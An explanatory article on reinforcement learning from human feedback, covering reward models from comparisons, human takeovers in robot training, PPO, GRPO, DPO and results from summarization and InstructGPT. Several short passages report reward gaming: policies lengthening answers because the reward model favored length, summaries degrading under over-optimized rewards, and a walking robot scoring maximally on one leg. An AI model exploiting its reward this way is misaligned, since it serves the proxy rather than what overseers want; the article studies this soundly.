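A person can also watch two runs, or short clips of them, and choose the better one. The algorithm treats the choice as evidence that the preferred one has a higher total reward under a reward function the person has in mind but hasn't written down. It fits a reward model that predicts such choices, and ordinary RL then trains the policy to maximize the model's reward.

This also adds up human approval over time, the mistake that sent the dog in circles, but here the person has judged the sum. Most people would choose a dog that walks straight home over one that circles, so a reward model that agrees with them has to give the direct walk the higher total. This only helps if somebody sees the circling, because a clip of the dog walking along the path looks the same whether or not it's about to turn back.

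Comparisons also spare the trainer from deciding whether a late burn deserves -3 or -6.

### Taking over the controls

A trainer working with a real robot can take control during a bad run, steer the robot out of trouble and hand control back, rather than waiting until the run is over to comment on it. This prevents damage and provides information about what the robot should have done.

One way to use that information is to train the policy to copy the person's actions, as the method HG-DAgger does. HIL-SERL, a robot-learning system from 2024, combines human corrections with RL. It stores the corrections alongside the robot's own experience and reuses this data many times, mainly to improve its estimates of how valuable each action is. Mo, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *OHP-RL* that this misses part of what a takeover reveals, because the person has also rejected the action the robot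 was about to take.

OHP-RL (Online Human Preference as Guidance in Reinforcement Learning) therefore records both. Call the person's action a_p, the rejected action a_w and the action that the current policy would take ã. Besides the usual RL updates, training reduces

β(s) (‖ã - a_p‖ - ‖ã - a_w‖),

where ‖ ‖ is the distance between two movements. Reducing this quantity moves the policy toward what the person did and away from what the person rejected.

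The weight β(s) lies between 0 and 1 and determines how much the preference counts in each state. After a takeover, the weight's target is above one half if the system estimates that the person's action is still better than the policy's, and below one half if it estimates that the policy's action is now better. In states where nobody intervened, training pushes the weight toward zero. The person therefore has less influence as the robot improves, and a clumsy correction needn't limit the robot forever.

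Mo and colleagues compared these methods on three robot-arm tasks. They also included SILRI, which uses takeovers to train a separate imitation policy and keeps the main policy close to it. An image classifier supplied an automatic reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise. The table gives the success rates after training, when nobody could intervene.

| Method | Press a bell | Push a ball | Move a sandbag |
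|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | 64% | 26% | 12% |
| HIL-SERL | 98% | 36% | 16% |
| SILRI | 100% | 46% | 66% |
| OHP-RL | 100% | 70% | 68% |

OHP-RL's advantage is clear for the ball but tiny for the sandbag, where SILRI did almost as well. The sandbag gap widened when the trainers stopped steering the arm back toward the task and only moved it away from danger. SILRI's success rate fell from 66 to 30 percent and OHP-RL's from 68 to 52 percent. This makes sense, because a robot that imitates a retreat learns to retreat, while one trained on a preference learns only that retreating was better than what it had planned.

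OHP-RL's developers ran these tests on only one robot, and HIL-SERL might have scored higher if its own developers had run it. OHP-RL also depended on the automatic reward. Without RL on that reward, its success rate on the bell task fell from 100 to 34 percent.

### Learning from demonstrations

Takeovers resemble demonstrations, in which a person performs the task and the system learns from the recording. *Imitation learning* usually trains a policy to choose the actions the person chose in the same states. *Inverse reinforcement learning* looks for a reward function that would explain the person's behavior and then trains a policy to maximize that reward.

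A demonstrator has to perform the task, while a person giving feedback in RLHF only has to judge the system's attempts. Knox and Stone give the example of a simulated helicopter, which takes an expert to fly, though many more people can tell whether a flight went well. Kaufmann and colleagues add that systems trained on demonstrations struggle to outperform the demonstrator, and that people often don't demonstrate the behavior they'd want from a machine. Someone who drives aggressively, for example, might prefer a cautious self-driving car.

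A further problem with inverse RL is that many reward functions can explain the same behavior. Suppose a satellite operator always waits for better data and burns if the threat is confirmed. That is the best plan whether the penalty for an unanswered threat is 100 or 1,000, so recordings of the operator's decisions don't show which penalty is correct.

One way to distinguish them is to have the operator choose between always burning early and the unreliable version of waiting, which leaves one confirmed threat in a hundred unanswered. Choosing the early burn points to 1,000, and choosing to wait points to 100. The operator can show how bad it would be to leave a threat unanswered without ever having to do so.

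Designers can also combine the two kinds of learning. OHP-RL, for example, begins with a small set of successful demonstrations, so the robot already has examples to learn from when the trainer begins to correct it.

### What counts as RLHF

The term RLHF has a narrow sense and a broad one. In the narrow sense, it means collecting comparisons, fitting a reward model to them and training a policy on that model. This use comes mostly from work on language models. Kaufmann and colleagues trace the name to papers by Askell and colleagues (2021) and Ouyang and colleagues (2022) and to OpenAI's announcement of ChatGPT, where it initially referred to learning from relative judgments.

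Two research groups independently introduced RLHF in 2011 under the name *preference-based reinforcement learning*. Christiano and colleagues still used that name in 2017, in a paper that others now cite as a founding work of RLHF.

Kaufmann and colleagues prefer the broad sense of RLHF, which covers any approach that uses human feedback to define an RL agent's objective. They count numerical scores, critiques of single actions, corrections, advice and comments in ordinary language as feedback, as well as comparisons. TAMER and COACH fit this definition, although neither learns from comparisons. The survey by Kaufmann and colleagues is narrower than their definition. It concentrates on methods that learn a reward model and leaves out those that use human guidance only to supplement an existing objective, as policy shaping does.

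An operator's choice between two simulated satellite maneuvers could be data for RLHF in either the narrow or the broad sense, but canceling a planned burn could provide data only in the broad sense.

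## How does a system learn a reward from comparisons?

Reinforcement learning needs a reward at every training step, which is far more judgments than a person can give. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained agents to play Atari video games for 50 million steps. At three seconds per step, one person would need almost five years without a break to judge every step. The researchers instead asked for 5,500 comparisons per game, which take about six hours at four seconds each.

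A reward model learns from the comparisons and then supplies a reward at every step, including steps that nobody has watched. Each clip in the Atari comparisons lasted 25 steps, so people saw at most 275,000 steps, or about half a percent of the total.

Kaufmann and colleagues point out other advantages of separating the reward model from the policy. Designers can train the reward model with standard supervised learning and test it on its own. The policy can also keep training on runs that nobody has judged.

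### The training loop

Christiano and colleagues start with a policy and a reward model, both neural networks with random weights. Training then repeats five steps:

1. The policy acts in the environment, and the system records what happens.
2. The system picks pairs of short clips from the recordings.
3. A person chooses the better clip in each pair.
4. Supervised learning adjusts the reward model to fit the choices collected so far.
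5. RL adjusts the policy to earn more of the predicted reward.

Except at the very beginning, these steps run in parallel, so the policy doesn't have to wait for the person. For the Atari games, the researchers first trained the reward model on 500 comparisons of random play, because a policy that starts by following an untrained reward model may learn bad behavior that further training never corrects.

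The loop has to repeat because the policy's behavior changes. A reward model trained only on a beginner's mistakes may score more skilled behavior inaccurately. When Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start of training, the reward model captured only part of the goal. In the table-tennis game Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and played the same rally over and over.

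The reward model is updated during training, so the reward that the policy learns from keeps changing. The researchers therefore used policy gradient methods, which had worked well with changing rewards before. They also asked most of their questions early. In the Atari games, the rate of questions fell by about half over the first 5 million frames.

Clip length also matters. With very short clips, people spent most of their time working out what was going on. Longer clips provided more information per comparison but less per frame. Christiano and colleagues settled on clips of one to two seconds, about the shortest for which judging time grew in proportion to length. People could also call a tie. If they clicked "can't tell," the system discarded the pair.

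### From choices to scores

To learn from a choice, the system needs a rule that connects rewards to choices. The usual rule is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. Let R(A) be the sum of the predicted rewards over all the steps in clip A. Then

P(A preferred to B) = σ(R(A) - R(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(-z)).

The function σ turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give a probability of one half, and the probability approaches 1 as A's lead grows. Chess ratings are similar in that the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one will beat the other. The sum has no discount, which amounts to assuming that people don't care at what point in the clip something good happens.

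Training minimizes the *cross-entropy loss*, which for each comparison is

loss = -ln P(the person's actual choice).

Suppose the reward model gives clip A a score of 1.2 and clip B a score of 0.4. The difference is 0.8, so the predicted probability that the person picks A is σ(0.8) = 0.69. The loss is -ln 0.69 = 0.37 if the person picks A and -ln 0.31 = 1.17 if they pick B.

The size of the correction also depends on how unexpected the choice was. The loss changes with the difference in scores at a rate of 0.31 if the person picks A and 0.69 if the person picks B. The unexpected choice therefore has more than twice as much influence on the scores as the expected one. A tie counts as half a choice for each clip, which moves the two scores closer together.

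The person judges whole clips, but the reward model has to score single steps. It can do this because it uses the same network to score every step of every clip. If the person usually prefers clips in which the agent hits the ball to clips in which it misses, whatever else happens in them, the loss is lowest when hitting the ball has a high reward.

People also make mistakes, even when the better clip is obvious. Under the plain Bradley-Terry model, a slip becomes almost impossible as the difference in scores grows, so a single wrong click can have a huge loss. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that people answer at random 10 percent of the time:

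P(A preferred to B) = 0.9 σ(R(A) - R(B)) + 0.05.

If A scores 10 points higher than B and the person clicks on B by accident, the loss is about 3 with this allowance and about 10 without it.

Christiano and colleagues found that people gave much more consistent answers when asked for comparisons than when asked for scores. They also tested both kinds of feedback with a program in place of the person, which removes human inconsistency. Comparisons still worked much better on simulated robots, where the size of the rewards varied a lot, but neither kind was consistently better on Atari games.

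### What comparisons leave open

Adding 10 to both scores in the example gives 11.2 and 10.4. The difference is still 0.8 and the predicted probability is still 0.69, so no number of comparisons can show which pair of scores is right.

This is harmless if every run has the same length, because adding a constant to each step's reward changes every policy's return by the same amount. But it can matter if the policy affects when a run ends. The robot in the maze got -1 for every step until it escaped. Adding 2 to each step's reward makes it +1. The new reward fits comparisons between clips of equal length just as well, but the robot would now do best by never leaving. Christiano and colleagues made all their runs continue without a visible end, though for a different reason. Seeing a game end would have given the agent information about the task that was supposed to come only from people.

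Comparisons also don't fix the scale of the rewards. If people choose A over B 69 percent of the time, the Bradley-Terry model implies a reward difference of 0.8, but that figure depends on how much noise the model assumes in people's choices. If the model used σ((R(A) - R(B)) / 2) instead of σ(R(A) - R(B)), it would assume more noise, and the same choices would imply a difference of 1.6. Christiano and colleagues therefore rescaled the predicted rewards to a fixed spread before using them.

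When people always make the same choice, it is even harder to infer the size of the difference from the data. The loss keeps falling as the gap between the scores grows, so only a separate limit on the network's weights stops the gap from growing forever. In the satellite example, a late burn had a reward of -3 and an unanswered threat had a reward of -100. The Bradley-Terry model predicts that practically everyone will prefer the late burn, but it would predict the same if the penalty for an unanswered threat were only 20. To distinguish a penalty of 100 from a penalty of 20, the operator has to make closer choices, such as between early burns and a policy that leaves one confirmed threat in a hundred unanswered.

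Some patterns of choices don't fit any reward. If people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, then A would have to score higher than itself. Swamy, Dann and colleagues note in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) that such cycles can appear when designers pool many people's choices, even if each person is consistent. A reward model will still rank the three options, but the order may depend on noise in the data.

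### Choosing which pairs to ask about

Asking a person to compare two clips is mostly a waste of time if one is obviously better. To find more useful questions, Christiano and colleagues trained an *ensemble* of three reward models. Each model learned from a different random sample of the comparisons, in which some appeared more than once and others not at all. The models tend to disagree more about behavior that the comparisons cover poorly.

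The system drew ten times as many candidate pairs as it needed and showed people the ones on which the models' predictions differed most. Suppose the three models give probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 that a person will prefer the first clip. A person's answer would be useful here because at least two of the models must be wrong. If all three give a probability of 0.5, they all predict that a person is equally likely to prefer either clip, and another answer would probably change little.

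The ensemble also provided the reward for training. The system rescaled each model's output and averaged the results, which reduces the effect of a mistake by any one model.

Christiano and colleagues call this way of choosing questions crude, and on some tasks it did worse than choosing pairs at random. One problem is that the models' predictions may differ in ways that don't affect which policy is best. Estimating how much each answer would improve the policy would be better but harder, and they left it for future work.

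### The language-model version

For a language model, the state is the prompt x and the action is the whole answer y, so each run has one decision, and the reward r(x, y) comes when the answer is complete. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual procedure. Developers train the model on examples of good answers. They then have it write pairs of answers to many prompts, ask people to choose the better answer in each pair, and fit a reward model to their choices with the Bradley-Terry loss. The reward model is often a copy of the language model with an added layer that outputs a single number.

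Since people only compare answers to the same prompt, the unknown constant can differ between prompts. Rafailov and colleagues show that this affects neither the predicted choices nor the best policy. But it means a poem that scores 3 isn't necessarily a better answer than tax advice that scores 2.

The last stage is RL with a *KL penalty*, a cost for moving the policy's probabilities away from those of a reference policy π_ref. The reference is usually the model as it was before RL. The policy π should make

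E[r(x, y)] - β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

as large as possible. Here KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of ln(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) over the answers that π writes. It is zero if the two policies are identical and grows as they move apart. The number β sets how much each unit of divergence costs.

Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. The reward model is only accurate for answers similar to those people compared, so the policy shouldn't move too far from them. Without a penalty, the policy might also give the same high-scoring answer every time.

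Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, A and B, with the same scores as before, 1.2 and 0.4. The reference policy gives each answer a probability of one half. The table shows three policies with β = 0.5.

| Probability of A | Average reward | KL divergence | Reward minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.80 |
| 0.83 | 1.07 | 0.24 | 0.95 |
| 1.00 | 1.20 | 0.69 | 0.85 |

Always giving the better answer earns the most reward, but the penalty makes it worse overall than giving B occasionally. The middle row is in fact the best possible policy. In general, the best policy is

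π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Each answer's original probability gets multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward.

To see why this is the best policy, substitute r(x, y) = β ln(π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β ln Z(x) into the objective. For each prompt, the objective becomes

β ln Z(x) - β KL(π ‖ π*).

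The policy does not affect the first term. The divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*, so no other policy can do better.

A smaller β makes the policy follow the reward model more closely. In the example, lowering β from 0.5 to 0.1 raises the probability of A from 0.83 to 0.9997. At β = 1 it would be 0.69, the same as the reward model's predicted probability that people would choose A. Only the ratio r/β matters, so doubling all the rewards has the same effect as halving β. Since comparisons don't fix the scale of the rewards, the designer can't judge the effect of a given β without knowing how large the rewards are.

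The best policy also depends on the starting probabilities. If the reference policy gives A only 1 percent of the time and B the rest, the best policy at β = 0.5 gives A about 5 percent of the time, even though A has the higher score. If the reference policy never gives an answer, that answer's probability stays at zero whatever its reward.

### How PPO searches for the best policy

Developers can't use the formula for π* directly, because calculating Z(x) would require scoring every possible answer to the prompt. Instead, they use RL to approach π* by trial and error, traditionally with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an algorithm published in 2017.

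PPO is a policy gradient method, like REINFORCE. The model writes a batch of answers and the reward model scores them. The program then subtracts the KL penalty from the scores and makes tokens (words or pieces of words) more likely if they led to a better result than expected. Writing answers takes a lot of computation, so PPO usually makes several updates with each batch, but after the first update the batch comes from a slightly outdated policy.

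PPO corrects for this with the ratio ρ, which is a token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that wrote the batch. For each token, PPO tries to increase

min(ρ × adv, clip(ρ, 1 - ε, 1 + ε) × adv),

where adv is the estimated advantage and the clip function keeps ρ between 1 - ε and 1 + ε. If ε is 0.2 and a token has a positive advantage, there is nothing more to gain from that token once its probability has risen by 20 percent. If the advantage is negative, the same happens once the probability has fallen by 20 percent. Clipping keeps each round of updates small, whereas the KL penalty limits how far the policy moves from the reference over the whole of training.

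To estimate the advantage, PPO trains another network to predict the expected reward. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), introduced in 2024, does not use this network. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, and each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average. If four answers score 1.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 0, the average is 0.5 and the advantages are 0.7, -0.1, -0.1 and -0.5. Subtracting the average also cancels the unknown constant in the rewards for each prompt. According to *ABC-Align* (2026), GRPO has become a standard method for training language models to reason.

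### Direct preference optimization

Rafailov and colleagues found a way to learn from comparisons without training a separate reward model or using RL. Their method, direct preference optimization (DPO), uses the formula for the best policy in reverse. Instead of asking which policy is best for a given reward, it asks for which reward a given policy would be best. Solving the formula for the reward gives

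r(x, y) = β ln(π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β ln Z(x).

Z(x) is still impossible to calculate, but it depends only on the prompt. The Bradley-Terry model uses the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt, so Z(x) cancels. Call the answer that the person chose y_w and the other one y_l. Then

P(y_w preferred to y_l) = σ(β ln(π*(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)) - β ln(π*(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x))).

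The probability now depends only on the two policies, not on the reward. DPO replaces π* with the model being trained and minimizes -ln of this probability over the collected comparisons, which is ordinary supervised learning on a fixed dataset.

In the example with two answers, the model starts out identical to the reference, so the implied difference in reward is zero and the loss is ln 2, or 0.69. If the person chose A, the update makes A more likely and B less likely. When A reaches a probability of 0.83, the implied difference is

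0.5 × (ln(0.83/0.5) - ln(0.17/0.5)) ≈ 0.8,

the same as the difference between the original scores. If people choose A 69 percent of the time, training stops there, at the policy that RL with the KL penalty would also reach. If they choose A every time, the loss keeps falling as B's probability approaches zero, whatever the value of β.

The size of each DPO update depends on how badly the model's implied rewards predict the person's choice. Rafailov and colleagues found that without this weighting, the language model could degenerate.

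DPO is simpler than PPO and takes less compute, but the model no longer writes and tests new answers during training. Suppose people prefer A to B, and nobody has compared a third answer, C, with anything. The model starts with the reference probabilities, which are 0.4 for A, 0.4 for B and 0.2 for C, and training changes its probabilities to 0.2, 0.02 and 0.78. A is now ten times as likely as B, so with β = 0.5 the DPO loss falls from 0.69 to 0.27. Yet the model gives A half as often as before and usually gives C.

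RL with a reward model would take the change into account, because the policy would write C and the reward model would score it. The KL penalty would also subtract 0.43 from this policy's objective. The score for C could still be wrong, since nobody has judged C. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) advises against using DPO when the comparisons cover the possible answers poorly.

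### How DPO compares with online RL

*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) proves that DPO and RL with a reward model lead to the same policy under ideal conditions. The main conditions are that both methods find their exact optimum and that the policy and the reward model can represent the same set of rewards. A reward model can't contain more information about people's preferences than the comparisons it learned from, so it isn't obvious why training one should help.

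In practice, online methods, which keep generating new answers during training, usually do better than offline ones. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared several methods on a language model with 8 billion parameters. In offline DPO, the model wrote all its answers before training. In online DPO, it wrote new answers before every update. The paper also tested semi-online versions, including one in which the latest version of the model took over writing the answers after every ten updates.

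They trained separate models for math, where a program checked the answers, and for general requests, where a reward model scored the responses. The table gives accuracy on a set of math problems and the win rate on AlpacaEval, a test in which another language model judges the answers.

| Training method | Math accuracy | AlpacaEval win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 47.4% | 27.3% |
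| Offline DPO | 53.7% | 53.2% |
| Semi-online DPO (every 10 updates) | 57.2% | 81.6% |
| Online DPO | 58.7% | 83.1% |
| GRPO | 58.1% | 75.2% |

All the methods that kept generating new answers beat offline DPO on both tests. Online DPO did about as well as GRPO in math and somewhat better on general requests, so fresh answers seem to matter more than RL. Even semi-online DPO got most of the benefit. But these results come from one starting model, and no people judged the answers. Lanchantin and colleagues also saw answers get longer during training on general requests, because the reward model favored long answers. They corrected for length when choosing which version of each model to test.

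Online DPO also needs judgments of the newly generated answers. Lanchantin and colleagues got these from the reward model or the math checker, so the method loses some of the simplicity that made DPO attractive.

The reward model may be part of the reason online methods do better. Zhang (2026) concluded from controlled experiments in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* that an explicit model of people's preferences is a key advantage of repeated rounds of DPO over a single offline round. Zhang then built an offline method that first learns such a model and then uses its predictions to train the policy. It performed about as well as repeated DPO and took about 42 percent less training time. The reward model can't explain the whole gap in the table, though, because the offline version there learned from the same reward model or checker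 as the online ones.

Swamy and colleagues suggest why a reward model could help even though it adds no information. Recognizing a good answer is often easier than writing one, just as checking a completed sudoku is easier than solving it. A reward model only has to learn the easier task, and RL then searches for a policy whose answers the reward model scores highly. DPO has to learn the harder task directly from the comparisons. In their experiments on summarizing text, they found less evidence against this explanation than against the others they considered.

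Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, work out when RL with a reward model should do better than DPO, and when it should do worse. If the reward model can represent people's preferences but the policy is too limited to represent the best behavior, RL with a reward model does at least as well as DPO, and online DPO can't always match it. If the policy is flexible enough but the reward model is too limited, DPO does at least as well. Small experiments with GPT-2, an old language model, agreed with both predictions.

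Shi and colleagues also find that DPO can need more comparisons. In a task they constructed, only k of d features affect the reward. After n comparisons, a suitably fitted reward model has a squared error roughly proportional to (k log d)/n, while DPO's is proportional to at least d/n. The difference is large when people care about only a few of many features. In their experiments with 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons, a reward model predicted preferences better than DPO's implied rewards when data were scarce.

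The quality of the comparisons may matter more than the algorithm. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites experiments in which better data improved results by 8 percent, while switching from DPO to PPO improved them by only 2.5 percent. It recommends PPO when the comparisons have limited coverage and the developer can afford four to eight times the training cost. For most other cases it recommends SimPO, a variant of DPO that needs no reference policy. These recommendations may not apply to models of every size. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) tested 20 variants of DPO under identical conditions, along with versions of GRPO, and found that the ranking of methods could reverse between models with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters.

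DPO is also harder to apply to a satellite than to a language model. A language model chooses every word of its answer, so in principle it can give any answer the probability that the formula for π* requires. A satellite's policy chooses when to burn, but it can't control whether new tracking data will rule out the threat. If designers applied the formula to whole runs, it would require a policy that makes lucky runs more common, which no policy can do. RL with a reward model avoids this problem by searching for the policy with the highest average reward across the possible tracking data.

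## What has human feedback achieved where no reward could be written?

Human feedback has taught a simulated robot to do backflips and a real one to set a table carefully. Nobody had a good formula for either goal, which also makes success hard to measure. Researchers therefore run many of their tests on tasks that do have a reward function, hiding it from the system during training and using it afterward to score the result. These tests give precise numbers, but only for goals that an automatic reward could have taught.

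### Backflips in under an hour

Christiano and colleagues taught Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, to do a backflip, land upright and repeat, using 900 human comparisons that took less than an hour. With 800 comparisons, they taught another simulated robot to move forward on one leg. They also used about 1,300 comparisons to teach a car in the driving game Enduro to stay level with the traffic. Enduro normally rewards passing other cars, so its built-in score would have taught the wrong behavior. The car stayed almost exactly level for a substantial part of each run, though changes in the background disrupted this.

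The researchers made these comparisons themselves and judged the results by watching. A video shows that a robot can do a backflip, but not how often training would succeed or whether someone less familiar with the system could have taught the backflip as quickly.

### Relearning a known goal

For a more exact test, Christiano and colleagues used eight simulated robot tasks, such as running or keeping a pendulum upright, with 700 human comparisons for each. The judges were mostly contractors who knew nothing about the algorithm. The researchers also trained some robots with a simulated judge, a program that always picks the clip with the higher hidden reward, and others with ordinary RL on the hidden reward.

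With 700 comparisons, the method nearly matched ordinary RL on all eight tasks. Human comparisons were usually between half as efficient and just as efficient as simulated ones, but on a task called Ant they were clearly better. The instructions for Ant told people to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright, and this helped more than the built-in reward's own bonus for staying upright.

The instructions for other tasks were just as specific. For Hopper, people had to look first at how far the robot moved to the right and use its height to break ties. The contractors were applying a goal that the researchers had already worked out, so this experiment shows that a reward model can learn such a goal from comparisons, but not that comparisons can settle a goal nobody has defined.

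The researchers also had to change the hidden rewards by removing a penalty on large forces in the robot's joints, because people can't see those forces in a video. Similarly, an operator watching a simulated satellite couldn't judge fuel use unless the display showed it.

Atari games were harder. Contractors played each of seven games for five minutes and then made 5,500 comparisons, while the researchers hid the score from the system. With only 3,300 comparisons from the simulated judge, the system matched or came close to ordinary RL in Pong and BeamRider. In Breakout and Space Invaders, it improved a lot but never caught up. Human comparisons typically worked as well as the same number of simulated ones or slightly worse, and often about as well as 40 percent fewer simulated ones. Christiano and colleagues suggest that human comparisons were less effective because people made mistakes,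 disagreed with each other, and worked at an uneven pace that left some stages of training with too few judgments.

With human feedback, the system never got past the first level of Qbert, possibly because short clips of the game are confusing. In Enduro, it did better with human feedback than with the built-in reward. A car that drives at random rarely passes anyone, so the built-in reward gave the learning algorithm little to learn from. People also preferred clips in which the car made progress toward passing, which shaped the reward without anyone having to design the shaping. A different RL algorithm trained on the built-in reward did about as well as the system trained with human feedback, so the feedback had made up for the first algorithm's weakness at exploring.

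Each result with human judges comes from a single training run, so small differences between games are hard to interpret. The experiments were cheap, though. Five hours of judging at the US minimum wage cost about $36, compared with about $25 for a day of computing.

In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) trained a system on both comparisons and recordings of people playing, without using the game's own score. It beat pure imitation in seven of nine games and outplayed humans in two. The comparisons therefore added something that the recordings lacked.

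### Getting by with fewer comparisons

At the start of training, a robot mostly flails, and choosing between two clips of flailing teaches it little. Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021), in *PEBBLE*, therefore let the robot explore before asking anyone anything. During this stage its reward is

r(s) = ln ‖s - s_k‖,

where s_k is the k-th closest state to s among all those the robot has already visited. The reward is high in unfamiliar states, so the robot learns to move in many different ways, and people then have something worth comparing.

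PEBBLE also reuses old experience, unlike the policy gradient methods that Christiano and colleagues used. It stores everything the robot has done and recalculates all the rewards whenever the reward model changes.

PEBBLE matched RL on the true reward in three simulated walking and running tasks, using 1,400 comparisons. Lee and colleagues gave an updated version of Christiano and colleagues' method more comparisons, but it still did not match RL on the true reward.

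A simulated judge made all the comparisons in those tests. Lee and colleagues then did the judging themselves for behaviors that the benchmarks didn't define. They taught Hopper to do a backflip with 50 comparisons and a four-legged robot to wave a front leg with 200. Christiano and colleagues used 900 comparisons for their backflip, although the two groups had no common measure of how good the backflips were.

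Lee and colleagues also found a flaw in one of the benchmark rewards. A simulated two-legged robot called Walker could get the maximum score while walking on only one leg, even though anyone watching could tell that something was wrong. With 200 comparisons, they taught it to walk on both.

Later work reduced the number of comparisons further. *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards* (Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues, 2024) introduced REED, which trains the reward model to predict both what will happen next and what people prefer. Every step the robot takes can be used to train the first prediction without a human label, so comparisons are needed only to learn which outcomes are good. The table gives the return as a percentage of the return from RL on the true reward, averaged over training.

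| Task | PEBBLE, 500 comparisons | PEBBLE, 50 comparisons | REED, 50 comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, walking | 74% | 21% | 66% |
| Quadruped, walking | 56% | 38% | 65% |
| Cheetah, running | 86% | 35% | 63% |

With 50 comparisons, REED always did much better than PEBBLE, and for the quadruped it even beat PEBBLE with 500. But in all these tasks a robot walks or runs. In two tasks with a robot arm, the version of REED in the table failed completely. Another version reached only 65 percent on one and 47 percent on the other, even with 10,000 comparisons.

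### What simulated judges can't show

All the figures in the table also come from simulated judges. Such judges are useful for comparing algorithms because they don't tire and they answer every method's queries using the same reward. Metcalf and colleagues could repeat each experiment ten times, whereas Christiano and colleagues had one run per task with real people.

A simulated judge takes its preferences from a reward function, so it can only be used where an automatic reward already exists, and its preferences can't differ from that reward. In *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers compared clips while the screen showed each clip's total reward, in case they couldn't decide. In some comparisons, most of them still preferred the clip with the lower total, because the higher-scoring one looked clumsy or indirect.

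A simulated judge would have picked the higher-scoring clip every time. Metcalf and colleagues also tested simulated judges that make mistakes, but a judge that sometimes misreads the reward is different from a person who wants something else. The volunteers were wrong if the hidden reward is the true goal, but if the goal is behavior that people approve of, a method that recovers that reward perfectly would learn the wrong thing.

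Success with 50 simulated comparisons therefore shows that an algorithm can learn a lot from each answer, but not that 50 answers from a real person would be enough.

### Summaries that people prefer

Language tasks such as summarization are a clearer case of goals without a good formula. The usual automatic measure, ROUGE, counts the words and phrases that a summary shares with one written by a person. It can therefore give a low score to a good summary that uses different words, and a high score to one that uses the same words to say something false.

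In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues trained language models to summarize Reddit posts. They collected 64,832 comparisons from hired labelers, fitted a reward model to them, and trained the policy with PPO and a KL penalty. Labelers then compared the models' summaries with the posters' own.

In "Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback", labelers preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on human feedback to human-written ones 61 percent of the time. They preferred the summaries of a model ten times larger, trained only to imitate human summaries, 43 percent of the time. A feedback-trained model with 6.7 billion parameters did better than both.

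Part of the gain came from length, since the feedback-trained models wrote longer summaries, which tend to cover more of the post. Correcting for length lowered the preference for these models by about 5 percentage points, but labelers still chose the larger model's summaries about 65 percent of the time. The larger model, trained on Reddit posts but not on news summaries, also summarized news articles almost as well as a model of the same size that had trained on them.

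ROUGE would have been a poor substitute for the labelers. It matched their judgments about 57 percent of the time on summaries from models trained by imitation, and about 50 percent of the time, no better than chance, on summaries from the feedback-trained model. When Stiennon and colleagues optimized ROUGE directly, summary quality peaked sooner and at a much lower level than when they optimized the reward model. Optimizing the reward model too hard also eventually made the summaries worse.

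Getting good labels took a lot of work. In an earlier project, labelers had liked summaries that the researchers considered poor. This time the researchers wrote detailed instructions, answered questions in a shared chat room and checked how often the labelers agreed with them. The labelers agreed with the researchers 77 percent of the time, while the researchers agreed with each other only 73 percent.

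The labeling took thousands of hours, so Stiennon and colleagues couldn't also pay people to write a comparable set of high-quality summaries for a model to imitate. Feedback beat imitation of ordinary Reddit summaries, but we don't know whether it would have beaten imitation of high-quality ones.

### InstructGPT

OpenAI then applied the method to requests of all kinds. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) started from GPT-3, a language model trained to predict internet text that often did not do what users asked. About 57 percent of the user requests in their sample were for open-ended writing or brainstorming, where there is no correct answer to check. Only about 18 percent were for classification or answers to questions, which automatic measures handle well.

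About 40 contractors wrote example answers for a dataset of about 13,000 prompts and ranked the model's answers to about 33,000 prompts. They ranked four to nine answers per prompt, which is an efficient way to collect comparisons because a ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs. The resulting models are called InstructGPT.

Labelers preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to answers from GPT-3, which has 175 billion. Human comparisons explain only part of this result, the best known in the paper, because the small model had also learned from example answers, while GPT-3 had no training in following instructions. GPT-3 did better with a few examples in its prompt. Labelers preferred the largest InstructGPT model to plain GPT-3 85 percent of the time and to the prompted version 71 percent of the time.

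A better test of the comparisons is to measure InstructGPT against a model with 175 billion parameters that learned only from example answers. InstructGPT beat that model about 73 percent of the time, so the comparisons and RL made a large difference beyond the effect of the examples.

Labelers who had produced none of the training data preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate as those who had. The model therefore hadn't just learned the tastes of a few individuals, though the new labelers were hired through the same companies. When asked to work from a given text, InstructGPT made up information 21 percent of the time, compared with 41 percent for GPT-3. It did no better than GPT-3 on tests of social bias.

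OpenAI still had to decide how to weigh conflicting aims when it used human judgment, but it set the weights in labelers' instructions instead of a formula. When a user asked for something harmful, an answer might not be able to be both helpful and harmless. Ouyang and colleagues told labelers to put helpfulness first when producing the training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation.

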